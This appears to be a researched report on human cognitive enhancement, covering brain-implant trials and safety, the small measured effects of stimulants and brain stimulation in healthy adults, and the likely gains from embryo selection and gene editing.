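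Paradromics is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, its first long-term implant went into a 68-year-old woman with primary lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The operation took four hours, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*. More than 400 electrodes record from the speech area of her brain, and a wire under the skin carries the signals to a transmitter in her chest. Michigan Medicine, the hospital system where she had the surgery, says researchers will follow her for six years.

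Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* reported in June 2026 that Synchron was preparing to start a pivotal trial that year. MedTech Dive reported that the company had already completed a feasibility study in which doctors placed the device accurately in all six patients. In November, WIRED reported that Synchron had paused trials of its second-generation implant because the device was not working as expected in the first volunteers.

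Synchron has paused enrolment in trials of its brain implant, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation. Synchron said that it chose to pause, without an order from the FDA, because of a fault in the lead, the cable that carries signals from the implant to the electronics in the body. It said that it had found no safety problem. The company is redesigning the lead and will resume enrolment when the new hardware is ready, but has set no date. Two of the five American centres that WIRED contacted confirmed that recruitment had stopped.

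Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film of electrodes that lies on the surface of the brain. Surgeons can slide it in through a narrow slit instead of removing a large piece of skull. In 2025 the FDA cleared it for implantation for up to 30 days, according to the blog Live in the Future. Surgeons mainly use it to map the brain before operating on a tumour or on tissue that causes epilepsy. The company now has a product and a supply of recordings, but it has yet to show that the film works as a permanent interface.

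Few people have lived with any of these devices. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a systematic review, identified 80 participants across 112 studies. Only 17.9% of the studies measured clinical outcomes, meaning changes in the patient's health or daily life. Most measured how well the decoder worked or how well the participant performed a task. Regulators and insurers will also want evidence of clinical outcomes, which is one reason a pivotal trial is such a large step.

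### Surgery, wear and removal

BrainGate has the longest safety record for electrodes inside the cortex. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) summarises results from 14 BrainGate participants, who kept their implants for an average of 872 days. Investigators linked 68 adverse events to the device, six of them serious. That is about two device-related events for each year a person had the implant, and one serious event every five or six years.

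About half of the device-related events were skin problems, mostly around the connector that passed through the scalp. A fully implanted device like Neuralink's has no such connector, so it should avoid many of these problems. No participant had an infection inside the skull that required hospital treatment or removal of the implant. Some of the worst events resulted from the surgery and the patient's medical history. Two participants with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after the operation, and a third, who had stopped taking blood thinners for the surgery, developed a clot in the lung. All three recovered.

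These are encouraging results for people with severe paralysis, but 14 participants are too few to reveal uncommon harms. A complication that affects one person in 50 would probably not appear in a group that size. Surgeons have more experience with electrodes placed under the dura. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation*, a review of BCIs in stroke care, puts the risk of infection at 1–3%, bleeding that causes symptoms at 0–4%, and permanent neurological damage below 1%. Most such electrodes have been temporary implants for epilepsy patients, and Xing and colleagues caution against treating epilepsy figures as rates for BCIs.

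Synchron implants its device through a blood vessel, which places different burdens on patients. In an earlier trial, four patients took two drugs to prevent clots for three months, then aspirin until the end of the first year. None had a blocked vein after 12 months. Eight mild side effects, mostly bruising, cleared up without treatment. Xing and colleagues note that a year of data from four people can't show how the vein will respond later or whether doctors could safely remove the device.

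Hardware problems have been more common than serious injuries. The best-known case is Arbaugh's retracted threads, which Neuralink disclosed on 8 May 2024, more than three months after his surgery. Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’* notes that the announcement gave the problem one paragraph and did not explain what had happened to the detached threads. The software fix meant he did not need another operation.

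Implants vary widely in how long they last. NSCEB states that many fail after the first year, often because the signal degrades or the battery runs down. But one person with a spinal cord injury used a surface implant at home for five years, and a participant in another study still felt touch from electrical stimulation after ten years. Xing and colleagues describe an examination of 980 electrodes removed from three people after roughly three to six years. It found damage to coatings, insulation and tips, although electrical tests did not always show how bad the damage was.

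When an implant fails, replacing it requires more surgery. Tissue can grow around the electrodes and stick to them, so removing them may tear the brain or cause bleeding. *Multifunctional material platforms for neural interfaces*, a review of implant materials, calls the lack of an agreed removal procedure a key obstacle to wider use. Someone who got an implant at 30 and worked until 65 would need three replacements even if each device lasted ten years, and more if they wanted to keep up with new models.

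Patients can also come to depend on a device that later stops helping them. A woman in Utrecht used an implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of those years it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of the implant became unreliable, although researchers found no technical fault, and she stopped using it 7.5 years after the operation.

A company's failure can have the same effect. Zheng and Meister noted that the main makers of retinal implants had gone out of business by 2024, and a patient whose supplier closes may have nobody to repair the hardware in their body. A redesign can also leave early volunteers with an outdated device, even if the company survives. Some people already had Synchron's second-generation implant when the company stopped enrolling new participants. A worker who relied on an implant to do their job could also lose their income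 if support ended.

### Why approval for patients does not extend to healthy people

The FDA approves a device for a particular use in a particular group of people. If LINK succeeds, the first approval may cover only people with ALS, even though earlier participants included people with spinal injuries. Neuralink would then need further evidence to add other patients. The FDA approved deep brain stimulation for advanced Parkinson's disease five years after approving it for tremor, and both approvals were for people who were ill. FDA guidance on implanted BCIs covers only devices that restore movement or sensation to people with paralysis or amputations. The agency advises companies developing implants for other users to consult it first.

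American doctors can partly get round this restriction because they may generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA has not approved, although the manufacturer can't promote those uses. A determined and wealthy person might therefore find a surgeon willing to implant a device meant for patients. But the surgeon and the hospital would take on the legal risk of operating on a healthy brain, and insurers would be unlikely to pay. A few enthusiasts might get implants this way long before ordinary office workers could.

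Justifying the risk to healthy people is harder. The woman in Utrecht could accept the dangers of surgery because for years she had no other way to start a conversation, but a healthy person can already speak and type. If one operation in 100 caused a serious bleed, there might be no cases in a trial of 30 patients, but there would be about 1,000 among 100,000 healthy users. Healthy people might do somewhat better than patients, since they are less likely to have the conditions that contributed to the seizures and the clot in the BrainGate trial, but they would still risk bleeding, infection and repeat operations.

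The FDA could in principle approve an implant for enhancement. It has approved breast implants for cosmetic use, so a device does not have to treat a disease. The manufacturer would have to show that users gain something they value and that the gain outweighs the harm.

There is still no evidence that implants benefit healthy users, and a company would need good reason to expect a benefit before it could operate on them to find out. FDA guidance requires even an early feasibility study to have an appropriate balance of benefit and risk. That reason could come from patients with implants outperforming healthy people by a wide margin at useful work, or from tests on people who need electrodes for a different medical reason. Many patients who have their brains mapped before epilepsy surgery can talk and type normally, so researchers could compare a temporary implant with a keyboard without adding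 an operation. A 30-day test might be long enough to detect a large gain in speed, but not to show that the gain would last.

A military might decide that an advantage in combat justifies risks that a medical regulator would not accept for office work. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology lists improving soldiers' capabilities, including control of drone swarms, among the potential benefits of brain-computer interfaces. Military use might bring implants to some healthy people sooner, but it would do little for everyone else's job prospects.

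### Forecasts so far

The companies intend to move beyond medicine. Paradromics says its purpose is to "restore and enhance human capabilities". Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once its technology has proved consistently safe, according to Contrary Research, which writes about private companies for investors. Neither statement includes a date.

Neuralink's forecasts for its human trials were too optimistic. Musk predicted at least four times, starting in 2019, that the trials were about to begin, according to a Reuters story carried by Virgin Radio Dubai. Current and former employees told Reuters that the company did not apply to the FDA until early 2022, and that the agency rejected the application. The FDA approved a first human study on 25 May 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the first implant followed in January 2024, between four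 and five years after Musk's earliest prediction.

It is unclear how far regulation is to blame for such delays, though NSCEB argues that the FDA's process can't keep up with the technology. In 2022 the agency was reportedly worried about the lithium battery in Neuralink's implant, about whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging the brain, and about wires moving to other parts of the brain (Myfxbook, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Gets FDA Approval For Human Trials*). Arbaugh's threads later moved out of his brain rather than to other parts of it, but this still suggests that the FDA was right to ask how well they would stay in place. Synchron's latest delay came from a faulty cable, and faster reviews would not have fixed that or the problem with Arbaugh's threads.

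Neuralink's numbers are also still small, at more than 30 implants in just under three years, or about one a month. The pace appears to have risen, since Jha and colleagues list only 12 participants for 2024 and 2025. By comparison, more than 244,000 people worldwide have received deep brain stimulation since 1997, an average of somewhat under 10,000 a year. Even so, only about 1% of Medicare patients with Parkinson's disease had the treatment in 2007–2009, a decade after its first approval.

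Jha and colleagues expect BCIs to spread just as gradually, and advise investors to plan for years in which only a fraction of eligible patients get one. Co-author Andres Lozano, a neurosurgeon, has implanted two Neuralink devices and consults for several device makers, so he is not hostile to the technology. Unlike the early makers of deep brain stimulators, Neuralink uses a robot to insert its electrodes, which might make the operation quicker and easier to repeat at many hospitals. But hospitals will still need staff to screen patients, train them and follow them up for years.

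## The measured effects of drugs and brain stimulation in healthy adults

Some healthy adults already try to sharpen their thinking by taking stimulants that doctors prescribe for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or for narcolepsy, which causes severe daytime sleepiness. Others buy or build devices that pass a weak current through the scalp. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, cite a representative survey in which 2.1% of American adults had used prescription stimulants non-medically in the past year, most often to improve their thinking. In well-rested adults, the average gains on laboratory tests are small, and there is very little evidence of any gain at work.

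### Reading an effect size

Researchers measure memory, attention and planning with many different tests, so they convert the results to a common scale:

effect size = (average score with treatment − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores vary. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) follow the convention of calling an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

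If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves the average treated person to about the 58th percentile of untreated people. On an IQ scale, where the standard deviation is 15 points, the same effect would be worth 3 points. The person's IQ wouldn't necessarily rise by 3 points, because someone may get better at recalling word lists without reasoning any better.

A gain in the laboratory doesn't necessarily become a gain at work. A test isolates one ability for a few minutes, whereas a lawyer drafting a contract needs memory, judgement and knowledge of the client at once. If memory isn't what limits the quality of the contract, a better memory will change little. A career also lasts for decades, but most drug trials measure the effects of a single dose over a few hours.

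### Stimulants in rested adults

Roberts and colleagues combined 47 studies of methylphenidate (Ritalin), amphetamine and modafinil in healthy adults who had slept normally. The average participant was in their mid-twenties. Methylphenidate and amphetamine are ADHD drugs, and modafinil keeps people with narcolepsy awake. All three affect dopamine and noradrenaline, brain chemicals involved in attention and motivation. The table shows each drug's overall result and the specific abilities that improved by a statistically significant amount.

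| Drug and ability | Effect size | Percentile of the average treated person | Points on an IQ-type scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, overall | 0.12 | 55th | 1.8 |
| Modafinil, updating information in memory | 0.28 | 61st | 4.2 |
| Methylphenidate, overall | 0.21 | 58th | 3.2 |
| Methylphenidate, recall | 0.43 | 67th | 6.5 |
| Methylphenidate, sustained attention | 0.42 | 66th | 6.3 |
| Methylphenidate, inhibitory control | 0.27 | 61st | 4.1 |
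| Amphetamine, overall | 0.21 (not significant) | 58th | 3.2 |

The result for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, is fragile because it loses statistical significance if any one of four studies is left out.

*The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), which combines 19 trials, also found a tiny average effect of 0.10, with no significant difference between 100 mg and 200 mg. Battleday and Brem (2015) were more optimistic in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects*. They reviewed studies published between 1990 and 2014 and found that modafinil improved attention, learning and executive function (planning and self-control) more consistently when the tests were complex. Many simple tests were designed for patients, so healthy people may already score too well on them to show much improvement. This is a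 fair criticism, but Battleday and Brem mainly reported how often studies showed a benefit, not how large it was.

Roberts and colleagues' data don't settle whether amphetamine produces any improvement. The estimate is the same as for methylphenidate, but the plausible range runs from −0.06 to 0.47, so the true effect could be zero or moderate. That is too uncertain to support their conclusion that amphetamine produces no improvement and that researchers can probably stop investigating it as an enhancer. *Enhancement stimulants* adds some evidence against a moderate effect. It reports a double-blind trial of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, which found no effect on any of numerous measures of memory, creativity and executive function. The trial was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed small ones.

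The most promising result is methylphenidate's effect on memory. Repantis and colleagues gave 16 men a 20 mg dose in one session and a placebo in another, and had them learn a list of 72 words each time. A day later the men remembered about 21 words from the methylphenidate session and 14 from the placebo session. The drug did not improve their logical reasoning, working memory or processing speed. The sample is very small, but the result fits earlier evidence. Roberts and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Ilieva and colleagues (2015), which pooled results for methylphenidate and amphetamine and found an effect size of 0.45 on delayed memory.

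The averages in the table may be too high. When a study tried several doses, Roberts and colleagues used only the highest. They also had to leave out 22 papers that lacked the necessary figures, and many of those papers reported no effect. Some earlier estimates were far larger. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites one meta-analysis that put an effect of methylphenidate at 1.4, more than three times the largest methylphenidate effect in the table. The article also concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil are no more effective than computer training, exercise or sleep.

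Caffeine, which most adults already take, has similarly mixed effects. In the trial by Repantis and colleagues, a separate group of 16 men took 200 mg, roughly the amount in two cups of coffee. They reacted faster in a test of sustained attention but did not clearly improve at anything else. *Effects of Nutritional Interventions on Accuracy and Reaction Time*, a meta-analysis covering athletes, soldiers and aerospace crews, reports no overall effect of caffeine on speed or accuracy. *Caffeine and Cognitive Functions in Sports* reports an effect of 1.07 on the accuracy of attention, but from two trials with 24 participants in total.

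*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) tested whether the drug raises exam marks, as it should if it helps people remember what they study. Of the three groups, totalling 75 participants, one took 20 mg before studying, another took it before the exam on the second day, and the third took only placebos. The drug did not improve exam performance. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8 or larger, so it can't rule out an improvement as small as the ones in the table.

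### The knapsack experiment

In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) studied a puzzle that, like many problems at work, is hard because the choices interact. The player sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must pack the most valuable combination that stays within a weight limit.

Packing the items worth most per kilogram first can miss the best solution. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg. One item weighs 6 kg and is worth £66, and two others each weigh 5 kg and are worth £50. The first item is worth the most per kilogram, but it leaves no room for either of the others. The best choice is to take the other two, for £100. Bowman and colleagues rated each puzzle from 0 to 4 by how many items a player must choose correctly before this simple approach finds the rest of the solution.

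Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 took part. In each of four sessions, held at least a week apart, they took 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo, in an order that varied between participants. These doses are at the high end of medical practice. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which capsule contained what. Ninety minutes after swallowing the capsule, participants attempted eight puzzles twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen added up the weights and values, so they didn't have to do the arithmetic.

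Two of the drugs made people try harder. Participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and moved six or seven more items in and out of the bag. With methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones with a placebo. Modafinil had smaller effects on effort, which could have been due to chance.

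Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this despite the extra effort. The average value of what they packed fell slightly on the drugs, apparently by about 0.3% of the best possible value. Each move also added less value with all three drugs. This is partly arithmetic, since making more moves to end up with the same bag lowers the average gain per move. But the first full bag participants packed also had fewer items in common with the best solution, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

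The drugs seem to have hurt the strongest players most. People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug, while weaker players moved up. Random variation would make someone's scores in two sessions less similar, but it wouldn't normally turn good players into poor ones. The experiment involved only 40 people, none of whom had used such drugs before, and regular users might learn to manage the effects.

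Participants also took standard laboratory tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and self-control. Neither their scores nor the drugs' effects on those scores predicted how the drugs would affect their performance on the knapsack task. A professional who does better on a memory test after taking modafinil therefore has little reason to expect the drug to improve their decisions at work.

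### Stimulation through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a steady current between electrodes on the scalp. Most trials use 1 or 2 milliamps for 10 to 30 minutes. The current is too weak to make a resting neuron fire, but it can make neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. Researchers who want to improve working memory, which holds and manipulates information over short periods, usually target the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

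Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) uses a current that reverses direction many times a second, and is meant to strengthen one of the brain's own rhythms. Al Qasem, Abubaker and Kvašňák (2022), in *Working Memory and Transcranial-Alternating Current Stimulation*, explain one theory of how it could help memory, in which each remembered item corresponds to a cycle of fast gamma activity and several of these cycles fit inside one slower theta wave. A theta wave at 4 cycles per second can hold ten gamma cycles at 40 per second, but one at 7 cycles per second can hold fewer than six. Slowing the theta rhythm might therefore make room for more items. *Research progress on the intervention of cognitive function* reports that stimulation at 4 cycles per second improved working memory more than stimulation at 7.

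Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation sends repeated magnetic pulses through the skull from a coil held against the head. The pulses induce electric currents in the brain that can be strong enough to make neurons fire. Doctors use the technique to treat depression. The equipment is bulky and someone has to position the coil accurately, so even if it worked reliably, it would be harder to use in an office than a device with a battery and two electrodes.

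Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) has been the most popular method of brain stimulation, and researchers have disputed the evidence for it for a decade. Minarik, Berger and colleagues (2016), in *The Importance of Sample Size for Reproducibility of tDCS Effects*, noted that several reviews had questioned whether it improves cognition, particularly in healthy people. *Limits to tDCS effects in language* reports no effect on word retrieval in healthy adults. It also suggests that journals' preference for positive results may have misled researchers into thinking the method works.

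The best recent estimate comes from *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which combined 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Every participant did mental exercises, some with real stimulation and others with a sham version that felt similar. Real stimulation added 0.19 standard deviations to the effect of the training, or slightly less than 3 points on an IQ-type scale.

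Most of that benefit may come from getting better at the exercises. Stimulation added 0.42 on tasks that participants had practised and 0.13 on other tests of working memory, though the smaller gain could have been chance. The difference between the two figures was not quite significant, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that the benefit is limited to practised tasks. But a professional needs an improvement that carries over to unfamiliar problems, and the evidence for that is weak.

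Trial quality is also a concern. Wang and colleagues rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias. They also cite the large ACT trials, in which cognitive training helped but real stimulation did not consistently add to the benefit. In a replication they cite, for which the researchers published their plan in advance, stimulation at either of two sites did not increase the capacity of visual working memory.

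In *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation*, Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues (2026) checked whether the average effects of this stimulation on learning movements had been calculated correctly. They could reproduce all three sets of figures. This rules out calculation errors, but the averages would still be biased if the underlying studies were.

The results for alternating current look better at first sight. In 2019 Reinhart and Nguyen stimulated the prefrontal and temporal cortex of adults aged 60 to 76 with current matched to the theta rhythm. *Theta-gamma-coupling as predictor of working memory performance* reports that 25 minutes of stimulation made the participants more accurate at detecting changes between images, and that the improvement lasted at least 50 minutes. To check whether the timing mattered, Reinhart and Nguyen also tested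 stimulation at only one site, at an untuned frequency, and with the two regions out of step.

The younger adults in that study were a comparison group and received only sham stimulation. Stimulation may therefore temporarily reverse some age-related decline, but the experiment did not test whether it can improve a young brain that is working normally. *Prefrontal theta—gamma transcranial alternating current stimulation improves non-declarative visuomotor learning* (Diedrich, Kolhoff and colleagues, 2024) also reported that stimulation helped older adults, this time in learning coordinated movements.

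Ociepka, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation for recall, attention control*, stimulated 62 healthy young people at 5.5 cycles per second, over the left frontal region in one session and the left parietal region in another. Neither session improved recall, control of attention or the ability to relate pieces of information to one another. Reinhart and Nguyen stimulated two regions in step with each other, so this wasn't an exact replication, but it does count against theta stimulation as a general method of improving working memory in healthy young adults.

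### Why the gains stay small

Roberts and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which performance rises as dopamine and noradrenaline increase towards the best level and falls beyond it. People with ADHD tend to have low levels, so a drug that raises them moves these people towards the peak. A healthy person may already be close to the peak and have little to gain. Different abilities may also peak at different doses, in which case no single dose would be best for a whole job. Caffeine seems to have a similar limit. *Effects of Various Caffeine Doses on Cognitive Abilities in Female Athletes* reports that low and moderate doses improved reaction time and attention, while a high dose only increased side effects.

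This would help explain why people who start with lower scores tend to benefit more. *Seasonal trends in methylphenidate use* cites several studies with this pattern, including the knapsack experiment. Skilled professionals are likely to start with high scores, so they would probably benefit less than the average for a mixed group. But people further from the peak don't always benefit. Scientific American's *A Safe Drug to Boost Brainpower* mentions a study in which methylphenidate did not help healthy elderly volunteers.

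Improving one ability can also impair another. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh (2013) in which stimulating one brain area helped people learn new numerical material but made them use it less automatically. Stimulating a different area had the opposite effect. Drugs that sharpen focus may make thinking less flexible. Battleday and Brem found a few studies in which modafinil impaired creative thinking. *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking* cites an early trial in which people did better on several tests but responded more slowly on others.

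The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. Repantis and colleagues found no losses with any of their three drugs, and *Creative therapy in health and disease* cites a study in which methylphenidate neither helped nor harmed creativity.

Regular use brings problems that a single dose can't reveal. People develop tolerance to some of caffeine's effects, and part of the benefit of a morning coffee may be relief from withdrawal. Caffeine typically has a half-life of about five hours, so half of a dose taken at 4 p.m. may still be in the body at 9 p.m. and disturb sleep. Someone who sleeps badly and takes more caffeine the next day may only be offsetting the effects of the lost sleep. For prescription drugs, *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* noted that no studies had followed healthy users over the long term.

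Stimulants help more when people are tired. *Doping in chess*, a German review, makes this point about every stimulant it covers, and *Sleep deprivation* describes a study in which 400 mg of modafinil reduced the decline in working memory after 36 hours without sleep. A surgeon on an emergency night shift might benefit, but the drug would restore part of the ability lost to tiredness rather than raise it above normal. *Sleep deprivation* also warns that repeated doses may not prevent a decline over a long period without sleep, and may make people overconfident.

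Participants can often guess whether they have received the real treatment, because a stimulant may make the heart race and a current may make the scalp tingle. Someone who expects to do better may try harder, which would inflate the apparent effect. This expectation could also explain why many users are convinced that these drugs help them even though the measured effects are small.

Small samples make these results harder to judge. A trial with two separate groups needs nearly 400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Testing the same people with and without the treatment requires far fewer people, but probably still more than 100. Most of the studies described here were much smaller. A small study that finds a significant effect has usually overestimated it, because only a large difference can reach significance with so few participants.

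### What a healthy professional could expect

Defenders of enhancement reply that small gains are still worth having. *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students* summarises a 2008 argument by Sahakian and colleagues that enhancers could benefit both individuals and society by making people more productive, and that policy should aim to maximise the benefits and minimise the harm.

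Society could in principle benefit considerably. If a treatment raised everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people scoring above the equivalent of an IQ of 130 would rise from about 2.3% to 3.6%. Among 100 million workers, that would be an extra 1.3 million people. But this calculation assumes that people near the top gain as much as everyone else, and the drug studies suggest they gain less. Scientific American describes a proposal by Oxford researchers to give enhancers selectively to the people who need them most. That fits the evidence better and might reduce inequality, but it would do less for the most skilled workers.

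A second reply is that averages hide people who respond well. Anatomy affects how much current reaches the brain, and people's dopamine levels differ, so a dose adjusted to the individual might work better than a standard one. Wang and colleagues also think the useful question is who benefits from stimulation and under what conditions. Few researchers have tested personalised treatment, so it could still produce larger gains, but it is hard to predict who will respond. In the knapsack experiment, people who responded well to methylphenidate tended to respond badly to dextroamphetamine, even though the two drugs act in similar ways. A professional would probably have to compare treatments on their own work, without knowing which was the placebo, for long enough to distinguish a small gain from normal daily variation.

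Combined treatments also deserve more research. The trials that Wang and colleagues reviewed paired stimulation with training, and the current added only 0.19. Other combinations might do better, but their separate gains may not add up. For example, two stimulants that both raise dopamine could push someone past the peak of the inverted U.

The evidence suggests that a rested professional can expect to gain about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on the abilities that a drug or device targets, or 1.5 to 3 points on an IQ-type scale. The gain from methylphenidate might be closer to 0.4 standard deviations for learning material and remembering it later. The gain in overall job performance is probably smaller and could be zero, and some strong performers may do worse. Even if the full 0.2 carried over to work, an employer comparing two otherwise similar people would find the treated one better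 only about 56% of the time. That could matter a little in a close contest between people, but it is too small to change whether employers need people at all.

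## Genetic enhancement and brain emulation as slower routes to larger gains

Larger gains in intelligence may have to start before birth. Companies now let parents choose among embryos by predicted IQ. One claims an average gain of about 7 points, compared with the 1.5 to 3 points that drugs and brain stimulation seem to offer rested adults. Gene editing, or copying a whole brain into a computer, might achieve far more. All these methods are slow because a child takes about twenty years to grow up and scientists are probably decades away from emulating a human brain.

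### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually gives a couple several embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict some of the variation in a trait such as height or intelligence. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score. Selection doesn't change the embryo's DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

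The average gain over an embryo picked at random is approximately:

average gain ≈ E(n) × r × σ ÷ √2

Here n is the number of embryos, r is the correlation between the score and the trait (so r² is the share of the trait's variance that the score explains), and σ is the trait's standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. E(n) is the average number of standard deviations by which the highest of n random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. The formula divides by √2 because the scores of embryos with the same two parents vary less than those of unrelated people.

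With ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. A score that explains 10% of the variance has an r of about 0.32, so the average gain is 1.54 × 0.32 × 15 ÷ 1.41, or about 5 IQ points. With 100 embryos, E(n) rises only to about 2.5 and the gain to about 8 points, so a more accurate score helps more than a larger batch.

Published estimates differ mainly in the assumed accuracy of the score. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos using real people's genomes. They estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and the scores available at the time.

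The American company Nucleus Genomics claims much more for the model it launched in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company advertises a gap of 14 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. But parents who didn't select would get an average embryo, so the gain from selecting is half as large, or about 7 points. Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. With that figure, the formula also gives about 7 points, so the company's arithmetic is sound if the 19% is right.

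That figure includes a correction for the unreliability of the test Nucleus used, which measures verbal and numerical reasoning. If only 60% of the variation in test scores reflected real differences between people, for example, the correction would raise a raw figure of 11% to 19%. The method is standard, but the corrected figure depends on an estimate of how noisy the test is.

Researchers also disagree about how good these scores could become. The blogger Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that common genetic variants explain at least 33% of the variance in intelligence scores, which would limit the gain from selecting among ten embryos to about 9 points. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the upper limit at about 6 points, less than the gain Nucleus says it has already achieved.

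| Estimate | Embryos | Variance explained | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues | 5 | about 4% (implied by the formula) | 2.5 |
| Worked example | 10 | 10% | 5 |
| The Infinitesimal, upper limit | 10 | about 14% (implied by the formula) | 6 |
| Nucleus, company claim | 10 | 19% | 7 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, upper limit | 10 | 33% | 9 |

### Why parents would usually gain less

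Some of a genetic score's apparent accuracy comes from family environment. Children of well-educated parents inherit their parents' DNA and also grow up in their homes, so a variant common in such families can seem to raise intelligence when it doesn't. This part of the accuracy can't help parents choose among their own embryos, which would all grow up in the same home. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* therefore argues that companies must test their scores on siblings.

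The historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score explains about 15% of the variance in years of education among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. Using the sibling figure in the formula would cut the expected gain by more than 40%. The score explains almost none of the variance among people of colour, because it doesn't transfer well to other ancestries. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, but all of them were of European ancestry.

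Practical limits of IVF reduce the gain further. Older women usually produce fewer viable embryos, and not every implanted embryo leads to a birth. If the best of ten embryos fails and the couple implants the next best, the expected gain in the worked example falls from about 5 IQ points to 3.4. *Questions and answers on our paper*, by the Carmi Lab group behind the 2019 estimate, adds that parents may want to select for several traits at once, which would reduce the gain in any one of them. Selecting for IQ alone could also raise the risk of autism and anorexia, since some variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to those conditions.

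A particular family also may not get the average gain. Carmi Lab checked height scores in families with about ten grown-up children and found that the child with the highest score was the tallest in only a quarter of them. Intelligence scores are even less accurate. In September 2026 the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify a couple's smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

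Parents can buy the service anyway. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes another company, Herasight, which also screens embryos for IQ. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) predicted that selection would have a significant but probably not drastic effect on society over 50 years, though large effects could build up over several generations. The later estimates fit that forecast fairly well, because a gain of a few points among children conceived through IVF would change the workforce slowly.

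### Repeated selection and gene editing

Laboratories might eventually fit several generations of selection into a few years. They would take stem cells from the best embryo in a batch, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine these with eggs or sperm from another selected embryo, and select again. If each round added 5 points, four rounds would add 20.

Scientists have grown eggs from stem cells in mice. To use repeated selection in people, they would need to do the same reliably with human cells, through several rounds, without building up genetic damage. They would also have to start with several couples to avoid inbreeding, so the people who paid for the child might be no more closely related to it than great-grandparents. The genetic scores used for selection might also become less accurate, because researchers derive them from existing people, and nobody alive has the combinations of variants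 that several rounds would produce.

Gene editing could introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, trying to disable a single gene to make them resistant to HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, most of which probably change IQ by only a fraction of a point, so a gain of 10 points might need dozens or hundreds of correct edits.

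Researchers often can't tell which variants to edit. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a variant that predicts intelligence may just sit close to the one that affects it. That hardly matters for choosing an embryo, but editing the wrong variant wouldn't raise intelligence. Editing tools can also cut DNA in unintended places or change only some of an embryo's cells. Each additional edit would increase the risk of harmful errors, which the child could pass on to its own children.

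Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but it is much harder. Doctors already treat sickle-cell disease by removing a patient's blood stem cells, editing them in a laboratory and putting them back. They can't do that with neurons, so the editing tools would have to reach billions of cells inside the skull, the same delivery problem that Merge Labs faces. One idea is to use ultrasound to help genes pass from the blood into brain tissue.

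Timing may be a bigger obstacle to gene editing in adults than delivery. A commenter on the online essay *We have to Upgrade* points out that many of the genes behind differences in intelligence act while the brain is developing. Changing them in an adult would probably do little. Some genes also affect how adult neurons learn, so editing might still have some effect, but nobody has shown that it can raise intelligence in a healthy person.

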